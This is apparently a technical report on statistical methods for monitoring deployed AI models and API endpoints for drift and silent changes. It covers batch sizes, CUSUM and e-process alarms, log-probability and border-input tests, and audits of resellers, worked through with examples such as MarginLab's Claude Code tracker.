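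The data are compatible with an index that makes a few jumps and stays level between them, and also with one that wanders steadily at the original rate. Setting aside the largest movement in a wandering series lowers the drift rate estimated from the rest, so a lower rate doesn't rule out steady wandering. Only eight of the 13 gaps between batches remained for the new estimate, and its upper limit of 0.151 is well above the original 0.086.

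If the index changes in jumps, it made one unexplained jump in about 21 weeks, and at that rate the chance of another within five weeks is about one in five. A five-week-old score would then probably still be accurate, but would occasionally be wrong by a lot. Zhang and Esposito also warn against reading the five weeks as a smooth forecast. One jump is too few to estimate the rate reliably, since the 95% interval runs from one jump every four weeks to one every sixteen years.

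The agent's critical failures, such as dropped sessions or sound that lagged badly behind the picture, seem to have changed more gradually. The unexplained weekly movement in their rate was 0.76 percentage points. It was still 0.67 when the late-May step was excluded, although zero could then no longer be ruled out. Two measures of the same agent may therefore need different schedules.

Zhang and Esposito did not calculate a best interval, because they knew neither the cost of a batch nor the loss from an out-of-date score. The square-root rule can still be used to estimate how large that loss would have to be to justify the firm's fortnightly schedule. The firm paid reviewers an average of $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If that is the cost of a batch and the drift rate is 0.086², a fortnight is the best interval when an error of 0.20 standard deviations costs the firm about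 $10,000 a week. If such errors cost much less, the firm should test less often.

### Evaluation is worth nothing if nobody can act on it

An out-of-date score does harm through the decisions people base on it. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation does not change the expected loss from failures if its results cannot affect repairs, either because nobody can make any or because their dates and content are fixed in advance. The agent behaves the same whether or not anyone tests it, and the firm still pays for the tests. κ is then zero in the square-root rule, and the best interval is infinite.

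Someone who uses a model through an endpoint cannot repair it, but can switch to another model, return to an older snapshot, rewrite the prompts or have people check the answers. Before choosing an interval, they should decide which of these steps they would take after a bad result. If they would take none, the money for evaluations is better spent on making one possible.

The value of a test also depends on how many repairs the firm can make. In one of Zhang and Esposito's examples, exactly one of two parts of an agent has a fault that costs 10, and repairing either part costs 1. A firm that can repair only one part must guess which, and gains 4 on average. Knowing which part is faulty raises the gain to 9, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can repair both parts gains 8 without knowing which is faulty and 9 if it knows, so the same information is worth only 1.

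Test results can also save money by showing when a model needs retraining. For Rahman and Tabassum's loan models, retraining only when the data had shifted far enough cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss of accuracy. These costs exclude testing, so the net saving would be smaller.

micro1 received results about every two weeks but changed the production version of the agent only three times in five months. Critical failures rose in April, peaked at 6.3% of interviews in early May and fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito suspect that the firm lacked fixes more than it lacked information, although the records would look the same if it had been saving up changes for a few large releases.

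The records also don't show that evaluations prompted the repairs. No entry in the firm's record of code changes cites an evaluation, and 63% of the changes came within a week of new results, compared with the 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence against a link, because the researchers' test detected the connection in only 37% of simulations where every change followed a result within three weeks.

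Evaluation before release may have been more useful. Reviewers' average impression score for a test version fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, and the problem never reached applicants. The records don't show whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own tests led the firm to reverse one of the June changes.

Slow repairs can cost more than slow detection. In the example of one drop a year that costs $5,000 a week, waiting six weeks to fix the drop after finding it adds an average of about $580 a week, more than twice the $240 for testing and undetected failures together. If that wait is the same whenever the result arrives, it does not change the best interval. But if the firm releases fixes only on set dates, earlier results cannot speed up a repair, and one accurate test batch shortly before each date would lead to the same fixes as weekly testing.

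## Choosing the batch size and the alarm rule

A monitor who has settled on an interval still has to decide how many runs to put in each batch, and how far the score must move before anyone calls it a change. MarginLab, a company that describes itself as independent of the large AI developers, has had to make both decisions in public. Every day it has Claude Code attempt 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and compares the pass rate with a baseline, which was 58% in January 2026. Late that month it reported a statistically significant fall to 54% over 655 runs. (Calculations with no named source are again original. Those for CUSUM use a standard approximation that is good to within about 5%.)

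### What 50 tasks a day can show

If a day's 50 runs are independent and the true pass rate is 58%, the day's score has a standard deviation of √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7.0 percentage points. At the 5% significance level, the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 13.7 points. One day's score therefore has to fall to 44% or lower to count as a drop from the baseline. MarginLab displayed almost the same threshold, ±14.0 points.

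Even that overstates the test's sensitivity, because if the true level drops by exactly 14 points, the day's score falls below the threshold only about half the time. The drop has to be about 20 points for an 80% chance of an alarm on a given day. A drop of 4 points sets off the alarm on 9% of days, compared with 5% of days when nothing has changed.

Pooling 655 runs, about 13 days' worth, reduces the margin to 3.8 points. A fall of 4 points just exceeds that margin, with a p-value of 0.04, but both published scores are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded fall could be above or below it.

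That margin is calculated as if the baseline were exact. In the Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter objected that MarginLab seemed to count the uncertainty in the new score but not in the old one. The thresholds MarginLab later published for Opus 4.6 support the objection. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists them as ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. The textbook formula for a perfectly known baseline gives ±13.8, ±5.2 and ±2.6, so the published thresholds don't allow for baseline error, and the last two are slightly too narrow even without it.

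If the 58% came from another 655 runs, the margin of error for the difference would be 5.4 points and the p-value 0.14, so the fall would not be significant. Another commenter asked why the chart began on 8 January when the model had come out in November. If the baseline came from an unusually good stretch, ordinary later scores would look like a decline.

The same 50 tasks appear to come back every day, and if so, the formula for new tasks overstates the noise. With the variance from the earlier example (0.08 for one run instead of 0.24), the margin against an equally long baseline is 3.1 points, and the fall is significant after all. But if conditions that each day's batch shares, such as server load, add noise of 3 points a day, the margin rises to 3.8 points, and with slightly noisier tasks it passes 4. Whether the fall is significant therefore can't be determined from the published totals,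 though results for each task on each day would probably be enough.

A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team wrote in the same discussion that a fault introduced on 26 January had been rolled back on 28 January. The fault was in the "harness", the software that wraps around the model and runs its tools. It could have affected at most three daily batches, or 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by 4 points on its own, it would have had to cut the score by about 17 points on each of those days. So it may have contributed to the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

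More data from the same model would have helped, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and the tracker switched to it. The best available figures for the period that followed come from Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, which reports a pass rate of about 54% in the first two weeks of Opus 4.6 and about 65% for its successor, Opus 4.7. These figures are weak evidence because Brown runs a service that resells access to competing models, and because a new model's score can't show whether the old one had declined.

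### How many runs a change takes

Suppose the baseline is known exactly, each run has variance s², and the monitor wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ with a 5% test. The number of runs needed is

m = s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm probability at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. With s² = 0.244 and a drop of 4 points, m is about 1,200 runs, which takes 24 days at 50 runs a day. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs, because δ is squared.

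| True drop | New tasks each time | Same tasks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 48 runs (1 day) | 16 runs (1 day) |
| 10 points | 190 runs (4 days) | 63 runs (2 days) |
| 4 points | 1,200 runs (24 days) | 390 runs (8 days) |
| 2 points | 4,800 runs (96 days) | 1,600 runs (31 days) |
| 1 point | 19,000 runs (about a year) | 6,300 runs (18 weeks) |

A baseline measured with B runs adds its own noise, so the requirement for the 4-point drop with new tasks becomes 1/m + 1/B ≤ 1/1,200, where m is the number of new runs. If B is 2,400, the monitor also needs 2,400 new runs. If B is 655, no number of new runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop, because new runs don't reduce the error in the baseline. It is easiest to add baseline runs at the start, while the model is still in the state that later scores will be compared with.

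A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark suggested in the frontpage discussion that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Even five runs a day would cost 30 times as much as MarginLab's current testing, but they would detect a 4-point drop within a day nearly 90% of the time if the baseline were exact and no noise were shared across the batch.

One of the faults Anthropic described in April 2026 shows how many runs a realistic case can require. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage points, detecting the drop would take about 2,100 runs with new tasks, or more than 500 a day over those four days. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks before release and found no regressions. It saw the drop only when it ran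 a broader set of evaluations.

Choosing tasks that are more sensitive to small changes can be cheaper than running more tasks. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) screened 2,336 science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions by giving each to the model four times. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. A small change in ability would hardly affect the scores on those questions, so NinjaHawk kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and has run the same 78 every day since late September.

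Ten days of this gave a baseline of 58.4%. The next ten days were 0.7 points higher and the ten after that 1.5 points lower, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. Assuming each question runs once a day, using new questions every time would have given a standard error of about 2.5 points, so repeating them roughly halved the variance. The reduction was smaller than in the 50-task example because questions near the edge also have the answers that vary most from run to run.

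NinjaHawk reports that the smallest change it can reliably detect in a ten-day window is 6.6 points, so a smaller real change could go unnoticed. When the project deliberately swapped in the older Opus 5, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, and the test did not detect a difference between the two models. The baseline and later windows would each need to last about 26 days to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3.8-point difference at NinjaHawk's 99% threshold.

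Selecting borderline questions can also bring in faulty ones, since a question may be borderline because it is badly marked rather than hard. Among 80 that NinjaHawk reviewed, eight seemed to have wrong answer keys and about 30 were ambiguous. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken, for example because their tests reject correct solutions. If results on the broken tasks don't depend on how good the model is, a 4-point drop on the sound ones appears as 2.8 points overall. Detecting it with newly drawn tasks then takes twice as many runs.

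### Why a daily 5% test must eventually be wrong

The sample-size formula assumes one test on a date fixed in advance. The date of a change is unknown, so a monitor has to test repeatedly. If it runs a separate test at the 5% significance level every day and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks and 79% after a month. Over a year, a false alarm is practically certain, and the expected number is about 18.

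False alarms also build up when each look tests the running average of all the data so far, but more slowly, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten looks and 37% after a hundred. It approaches 100% if the testing never stops, because random variation eventually carries the average past a fixed limit of 1.96 standard deviations.

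MarginLab's method creates more chances for a false alarm, because it reports a significant difference in the daily, weekly or monthly rate. On any day, a model that hasn't changed has about a 13% chance of failing at least one of the three tests. The weekly and monthly windows also overlap from day to day, so a false alarm in either test can last for days and look like a persistent problem.

Brown's post contains a likely example. After 95 days of tracking, Brown reports that the latest daily score, about 52%, is significantly below the 65% baseline. If a day has 50 runs, that gap is almost exactly at the 5% significance threshold, and a stable model would show about five gaps that large in 95 days. Brown also describes a decline over roughly a week, which would be better evidence, but gives only the last day's score.

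A stricter daily threshold would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of small drops. If the alarm responds only to falls, limiting false alarms to one a year requires a threshold of 19 points. A 4-point drop would then take an average of ten weeks to set off the alarm, because the rule uses only one day's results at a time. A better rule has to combine results from several days.

### CUSUM, step by step

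CUSUM, which factories have used for decades, adds up shortfalls over successive batches.

1. Choose the smallest drop worth catching, δ, and set aside half of it as an allowance. For a 4-point drop the allowance is 2 points.
2. After each batch, subtract the score from the baseline, then subtract the allowance.
3. Add the result to a running sum. If the sum is negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum passes a threshold H.

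In one line, with p₀ for the baseline and yₜ for the latest score,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + p₀ − yₜ − δ/2)

Here is how it works over six days with a baseline of 58%:

| Day | Score | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 62% | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 52% | +4 | 10 |
| 5 | 58% | −2 | 8 |
| 6 | 46% | +10 | 18 |

While the model is stable, the allowance lowers the sum by an average of 2 points a day. Without the reset, the sum would keep falling, and a later drop would take longer to trigger the alarm. After a 4-point drop, the sum rises by an average of 2 points a day.

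Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. With 50 new tasks a day, H = 43 points gives one false alarm a year on average, and a 4-point drop takes about 19 days to detect. With the same tasks each day and the smaller variance used above, a lower threshold gives the same false-alarm rate, and the drop takes between eight and nine days to detect.

"One false alarm a year" is an average. The gaps between false alarms vary widely, and the chance of at least one in any particular year is about 63%. If the drop is the size CUSUM was tuned to detect, no rule with the same average gap between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting it.

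A sum designed for one size of drop also detects other sizes, though more slowly than a sum designed for them. A sum designed for 4-point drops detects a 20-point drop in under three days. One designed for 20-point drops detects them in under two days, but takes about seven weeks to detect a 4-point drop. Someone worried about both can run the two sums side by side and allow each one false alarm every two years, which lengthens the delay for the 4-point drop from 19 days to about 23. Another sum with the signs reversed would detect improvements, but it would also need to be allocated a share of the allowed false alarms.

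An error in the baseline matters far more. If the baseline is 1 point too high, every ordinary day looks slightly bad, and the average time between false alarms falls from a year to four months. If it is 2 points too high, the average is under two months. A baseline from 655 runs with new tasks has a standard error of 1.9 points, so errors of this size would be common.

### The e-process, step by step

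An e-process limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on and however often anyone checks the result.

It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the pass rate is still 58%. Suppose the gambler thinks the rate has fallen to 54%.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each pass, multiply the stake by 0.54/0.58, or 0.931.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.46/0.42, or 1.095.
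4. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

These multipliers make the bets fair if the model hasn't changed. At a true rate of 58%, the average multiplier is 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 1.095, which equals 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, a result called Ville's inequality. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole life of the test. Setting it at 100 lowers that limit to 1%.

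A day with 25 passes out of 50 multiplies the stake by 1.63, and a day with 29 passes, which matches the baseline, multiplies it by 0.85. If the pass rate has been 54% since the first run, the stake reaches 20 after about 920 runs, or a little over 18 days.

Real changes rarely begin just as monitoring starts. While the model is stable the gambler keeps losing, and after 100 days without a change the stake is typically around a ten-millionth of a dollar. A 4-point drop that began then would take about four months to detect, because the gambler would first have to win back the losses.

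One remedy is to divide the dollar into 365 equal parts and start a new series of bets with one part each day for a year. The alarm still sounds when the total reaches $20, and the 5% guarantee still holds. Whenever the drop comes, one series has only just begun. Its stake has to grow from 1/365 of a dollar to $20, which takes at most about eight weeks on average. A CUSUM would take 37 days if its threshold were raised until the chance of a false alarm in a year was also about 5%.

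The two methods are closely related. CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the stake, which turns multiplication into addition, and resets it to zero whenever it goes negative. The reset helps CUSUM detect a change quickly after a long quiet period, but it also restarts the test an unlimited number of times, so random variation will eventually cause a false alarm.

CUSUM is the more sensible choice for a team that monitors a model for its own use and can check an alarm with an extra batch. Someone who intends to publicly accuse a provider of degrading a model has more reason to use the e-process, because a single false alarm could do lasting harm and readers will want to check the result on days they choose.

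Both guarantees depend on an accurate baseline. If the true rate was already 57%, the bets above are slightly favourable and the 5% limit no longer holds. A monitor can instead bet against the lowest rate consistent with the baseline data, but for 655 runs that is about 54%, and those bets would never reveal a fall to 54%. The multipliers also assume independent runs, so the bets have to account for noise shared across a batch, for instance by treating each day's score as one observation.

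### Fifty runs a day or 350 a week

Both schedules use the same number of runs. With CUSUM allowed one false alarm a year, either schedule takes about 970 runs to detect a 4-point drop, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many runs follow the drop and hardly at all on how they are grouped. The next table gives the average delay in days, assuming the drop is equally likely to happen at any time between batches, with the threshold set separately for each case.

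| Change | 50 a day | 350 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4-point drop | 19 days | 16 days |
| 4-point drop, 3 points of noise shared by each batch | 21 days | 31 days |
| 20-point drop | 1 day | 3.5 days |

The weekly schedule is slightly faster in the first row because all 350 runs in the next batch measure the new level at once, but the difference is too small to base a decision on.

A 20-point drop takes only about 80 runs to detect. Daily batches provide that many in under two days, even if the drop comes just after a batch. With weekly batches, the next measurement may be a full week away, and the batch is then far larger than needed. Weekly batches can also miss short faults entirely. If each weekly batch is run at a single time, a fault lasting about two days, like the one in Claude Code in late January, has only a 29% chance of overlapping with a batch.

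Shared noise also favours daily testing, as the second row shows, because it partly averages out over the week's seven batches.

So daily batches are the better default, unless each test has a large fixed cost, such as hiring reviewers or setting up equipment. In that case, the cost-based intervals worked out earlier apply. It is also possible to run the batches daily and check the sum weekly, but this slows the response to large drops and saves only the little time needed to check the sum each day.

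### The price of watching many behaviours

Most teams monitor more than one score. Suppose a team tracks 20 behaviours, such as accuracy, refusals and politeness, with a separate CUSUM for each. If each CUSUM is allowed one false alarm a year, the team will get about 20 a year. To bring the total down to one a year, the team has to limit each CUSUM to one false alarm in 20 years. The delay in detecting a 4-point drop then rises from 19 days to 37. With 100 behaviours it rises to 47 days, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of behaviours.

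The runs are the larger expense. Those delays are based on 50 runs a day for each behaviour. If 20 behaviours share 50 runs a day and each run measures only one of them, each behaviour gets 2.5 runs a day, and a 4-point drop takes more than a year to detect. Scoring the same answers for several behaviours avoids much of this extra delay.

The same correction applies to a single comparison between two dates. With 20 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Testing each at 0.25% lowers the overall chance to 5%, but each test needs about 1.9 times as many runs. A team that prefers a few false alarms to a missed change can use a looser threshold and repeat only the suspicious tests on fresh data. Anthropic's 3% drop was more convincing than one bad result among many because it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

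The people running a monitor should also test its alarm by changing something on purpose, so that they find any weakness before a real change happens. NinjaHawk lowered the model's reasoning effort from high to medium and then to low. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points and 8.3 points, with standard errors of 3.9 and 4.5, so neither fall would be significant even at the usual 5% level. The same changes shortened the output by 26% and 62%. At that sample size, accuracy was a poor measure for detecting lower effort.

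### Why rare behaviours need far larger batches

Some of the behaviours that matter most, such as giving dangerous instructions or deleting a user's files, may happen in 1 in 1,000 requests or less often. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 50 runs a day would produce one case every 20 days on average. A batch of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of containing no cases, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one.

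Detecting a change in the rate is harder still. If the behaviour goes from one in 1,000 runs to two in 1,000, an 80% chance of noticing takes about 12,000 runs, which is 240 days at 50 a day. Over 12,000 runs, the expected count rises from 12 to 24. With fewer runs, the ranges of likely counts at the two rates overlap too much to tell them apart. In general, the number of runs needed to notice that a rare behaviour has doubled is about 12 divided by its original rate, or 120,000 runs for a rate of one in 10,000.

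If the behaviour should never happen, one confirmed case is enough to act on without a significance test. The batch size then determines only how soon the first case is likely to appear.

More often, the practical choice is to replace ordinary requests with prompts written to provoke the behaviour. If a set of difficult prompts produces it 10% of the time, about 100 runs are enough to notice a doubling. The drawback is that the true rate on these prompts is different from the rate on ordinary requests. An update could make the model more careful with obviously risky requests and leave its behaviour on everyday ones unchanged, or the reverse.

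Faults can also be rare because they need unusual conditions. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model repeatedly lost the reasons for its earlier actions. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A batch of tasks that each start in a new session and run without a break would have missed the bug whether it had 50 tasks or 50,000, but a few dozen sessions left idle for more than an hour might have caught it.

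## Running cheap tests often and costly evaluations seldom

It takes hundreds or thousands of runs to show that a model has become slightly worse at a task. Finding out only whether it is still the same model takes far fewer, because almost any change to its weights or software slightly alters the probabilities of the tokens it might write. Some tests of this kind are cheap enough to run every hour, so a monitor can keep the full evaluation for times when something has probably changed. (Calculations with no named source are again original.)

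### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of text, one from the current endpoint and one from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. In the main experiments, each sample contained about ten answers to each of the same 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia.

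The test counts two answers as similar if they have many of the same tokens in the same positions. The distance between the samples is

(average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If both samples of answers come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. To check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the tester runs a permutation test, shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recalculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original.

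In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test detected altered models, such as quantized ones, 77.4% of the time in the median case. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits at a dollar each would cost nearly $9,000 a year.

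### Reading the probabilities of a single token

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by getting more information from each answer. Some endpoints report the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the token they return. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record those log probabilities. The readings vary a little between identical requests, mostly because of rounding, so the method compares averages:

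1. Collect N readings from each of two periods.
2. For each token on the lists, calculate its average log probability in each period. If a token is missing from a reading, use the lowest value on that reading's list.
3. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
4. Shuffle the readings between the two periods many times, as in model equality testing, to get a p-value.

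For example, if three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2.

To compare this method with other methods, the researchers altered each of five small open-weight models in 58 ways. They trained some versions a little further, added random noise to the weights of others and deleted some of the weights in the rest. The detection score in the table is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison with the unchanged model. Guessing would score 0.5. The prices are those of GPT-4.1.

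| Method | Detection score | One sample per prompt every hour, per year | A complete test every hour, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 | $2.80 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | $6,600 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | $2,900 |

The third column gives the published yearly costs. The $0.14 covers only one request an hour, but a complete test in the benchmark used 20 requests, ten from each period. The last column therefore shows the published costs of all three methods multiplied by 20, which leaves log-probability tracking about a thousand times cheaper than model equality testing.

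Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions in detecting changes is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The difference is clearer for very small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra questions to detect it reliably, and half for model equality testing.

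The main drawback is that log probabilities are often unavailable. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make requests more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which would raise the cost of one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

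### How often endpoints changed

Chauvin and colleagues used this method in the field study described earlier. The 37 suspected changes were on 29 of the 189 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. The table shows the rate for each provider. The intervals were calculated for this report, assuming that changes happen independently.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year | 95% interval |
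|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 5.1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
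| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | too little data |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The true uncertainty is wider, because a provider that replaces its hardware or software may alter many endpoints at once. Even so, the gap between Fireworks and OpenAI is probably real, though most of the other differences could be due to chance. Someone choosing a schedule should use the rate for their own provider if there is enough data, and otherwise assume about one change a year.

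### What sets the delay and the false-alarm rate

In the field study, each of the two neighbouring windows held 24 hourly readings. The study flagged a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was also more than 12 standard deviations above its running average over 100 readings. An S of 1.0 is a large shift, meaning that the probability of a typical token on the list has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

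Suppose a sudden change shifts the log probabilities by an average of D. After k hours, k of the 24 readings in the newer window come from the changed model, so S is about kD/24. It reaches the alarm threshold of 1.0 after 24/D hours, which is a day for a shift of 1 and six hours for a shift of 4. After the first day S starts to fall, because changed readings begin to enter the older window, and after two days it is back to normal. A shift smaller than 1 therefore never triggers an alarm, however long it lasts, and a shift smaller than 4 doesn't trigger one if it lasts only six hours.

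Sending four requests an hour would fill the window in six hours instead of 24 and cost only 57 cents a year. But six-hour windows would no longer cancel out a daily cycle, if the endpoint has one.

The 12-standard-deviation rule matters mostly on noisy endpoints. If S averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the rule requires S to reach only 0.34, so the higher limit of 1.0 determines when the alarm goes off. If S averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, S must reach 1.5. Anyone copying this rule should calculate the running average and standard deviation from readings that end at least a day before the current one. Otherwise, the rising values of S after a sudden change inflate the standard deviation, and from the fourth hour S can no longer be 12 standard deviations above the average.

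A threshold of 12 standard deviations would practically rule out false alarms if S followed a normal distribution, but real readings may not. For an arbitrary distribution, the threshold guarantees only that false alarms occur in at most one reading in 145, or about 60 a year with hourly readings. The field data give a lower limit of 0.86 false alarms per endpoint per year, even if all 37 flags were false. OpenAI's endpoints had no flags, which suggests a rate below 0.5, at least for endpoints as quiet as those.

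### Comparing with a fixed baseline

A monitor can also compare the latest readings with a stored set from weeks or months earlier, to catch slow drift that comparisons between neighbouring windows miss. This takes no extra requests.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, called Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares them with the baseline using a permutation test. Like the e-process described earlier, it accumulates evidence from successive tests. When the total passes a threshold, it reports a change and takes the newest answers as its baseline.

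Leshin and colleagues tested the method on a model they hosted themselves, collecting a round of answers every hour. It detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and different serving software at the first opportunity. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 rounds to detect. A rule that compared only neighbouring rounds could easily have missed this change, because no single round gave strong enough evidence.

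The system doesn't need log probabilities, but 800 requests every four hours add up to about 1.75 million a year, compared with 8,760 for one request an hour.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a cheaper test for endpoints that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely start of the answer.

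A model gives each possible token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens tie, each appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the weights raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and detecting the change would take about 300,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so nearly all the answers become the same.

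With an ordinary prompt, one token is clearly ahead. At a low temperature the model always returns that token, both before and after a small change, so the answers reveal nothing. For two leading tokens, the paper's formula for the amount of evidence in each answer reduces to

p(1 − p) × (Δ/T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and Δ is the change in the gap between their scores. For a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T falls. For any other prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the evidence falls to zero.

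This test is possible because rounding noise produces many exact ties, which in theory should almost never happen. The same noise makes accuracy harder to measure.

To find border inputs, the researchers send thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

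Three answers per prompt are too few for the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm if either of the tied tokens fails to appear. If the two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time by chance, so at least one of the five prompts would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. The researchers instead measure how far each answer's share has moved from the baseline and average this over the five prompts.

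On nine altered open-weight models, the method scored 0.90 for detection, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing cost $67 a year and scored 0.88, hence the claimed thirtyfold saving. The $2.20 covers a complete check every hour, but the $0.14 for log-probability tracking does not. Comparing ten new log-probability readings an hour with a stored baseline would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods are closer in price than the published figures suggest.

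The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They had chosen the endpoints partly for their low prices, so the result may not hold for the most expensive models. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint but not on Amazon's.

Before that survey, the researchers had monitored 53 other endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year (95% interval 1.0 to 4.7). This rate is higher than in the log-probability study, which may be due to a more sensitive test, a different choice of endpoints or chance. A shift counted as a change only if it lasted at least four days, so detection took at least that long. Hourly monitoring would complete the same number of checks in four hours and cost an average of $0.52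 per endpoint per year.

One of the eight has a clear explanation. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the provider Together AI had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Together AI had announced the switch publicly, but software that used the old name would have kept working without warning.

Border inputs stop working when the model changes, so the monitor has to find new ones after each alarm. Finding them costs less than a cent on a cheap endpoint.

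### Auditing companies that resell access

Relays are companies that pass requests on to models run by others. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. An auditor compares the relay with the model's official endpoint rather than with the relay's own past behaviour.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask a model to pick an item, such as a number or a colour, from a short list. Models differ in how often they pick each item. The auditor collects 50 answers to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint, using a chi-squared test on the counts of each answer. This gives a p-value for each prompt, and the auditor combines the five into one. The researchers tried all 240 ways of swapping one of 16 models for another, and the audit detected nearly all of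 them. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

Running this audit every day would cost between $1 and $18 a year, but like any daily test at the 5% level, it would give too many false alarms without a stricter threshold or a rule that accumulates evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar identity check that uses about 120 one-token requests. It rejects the right model 10.6% of the time and accepts a different one equally often. That error rate may be acceptable for a single audit, but hourly checks would give more than 900 false alarms a year.

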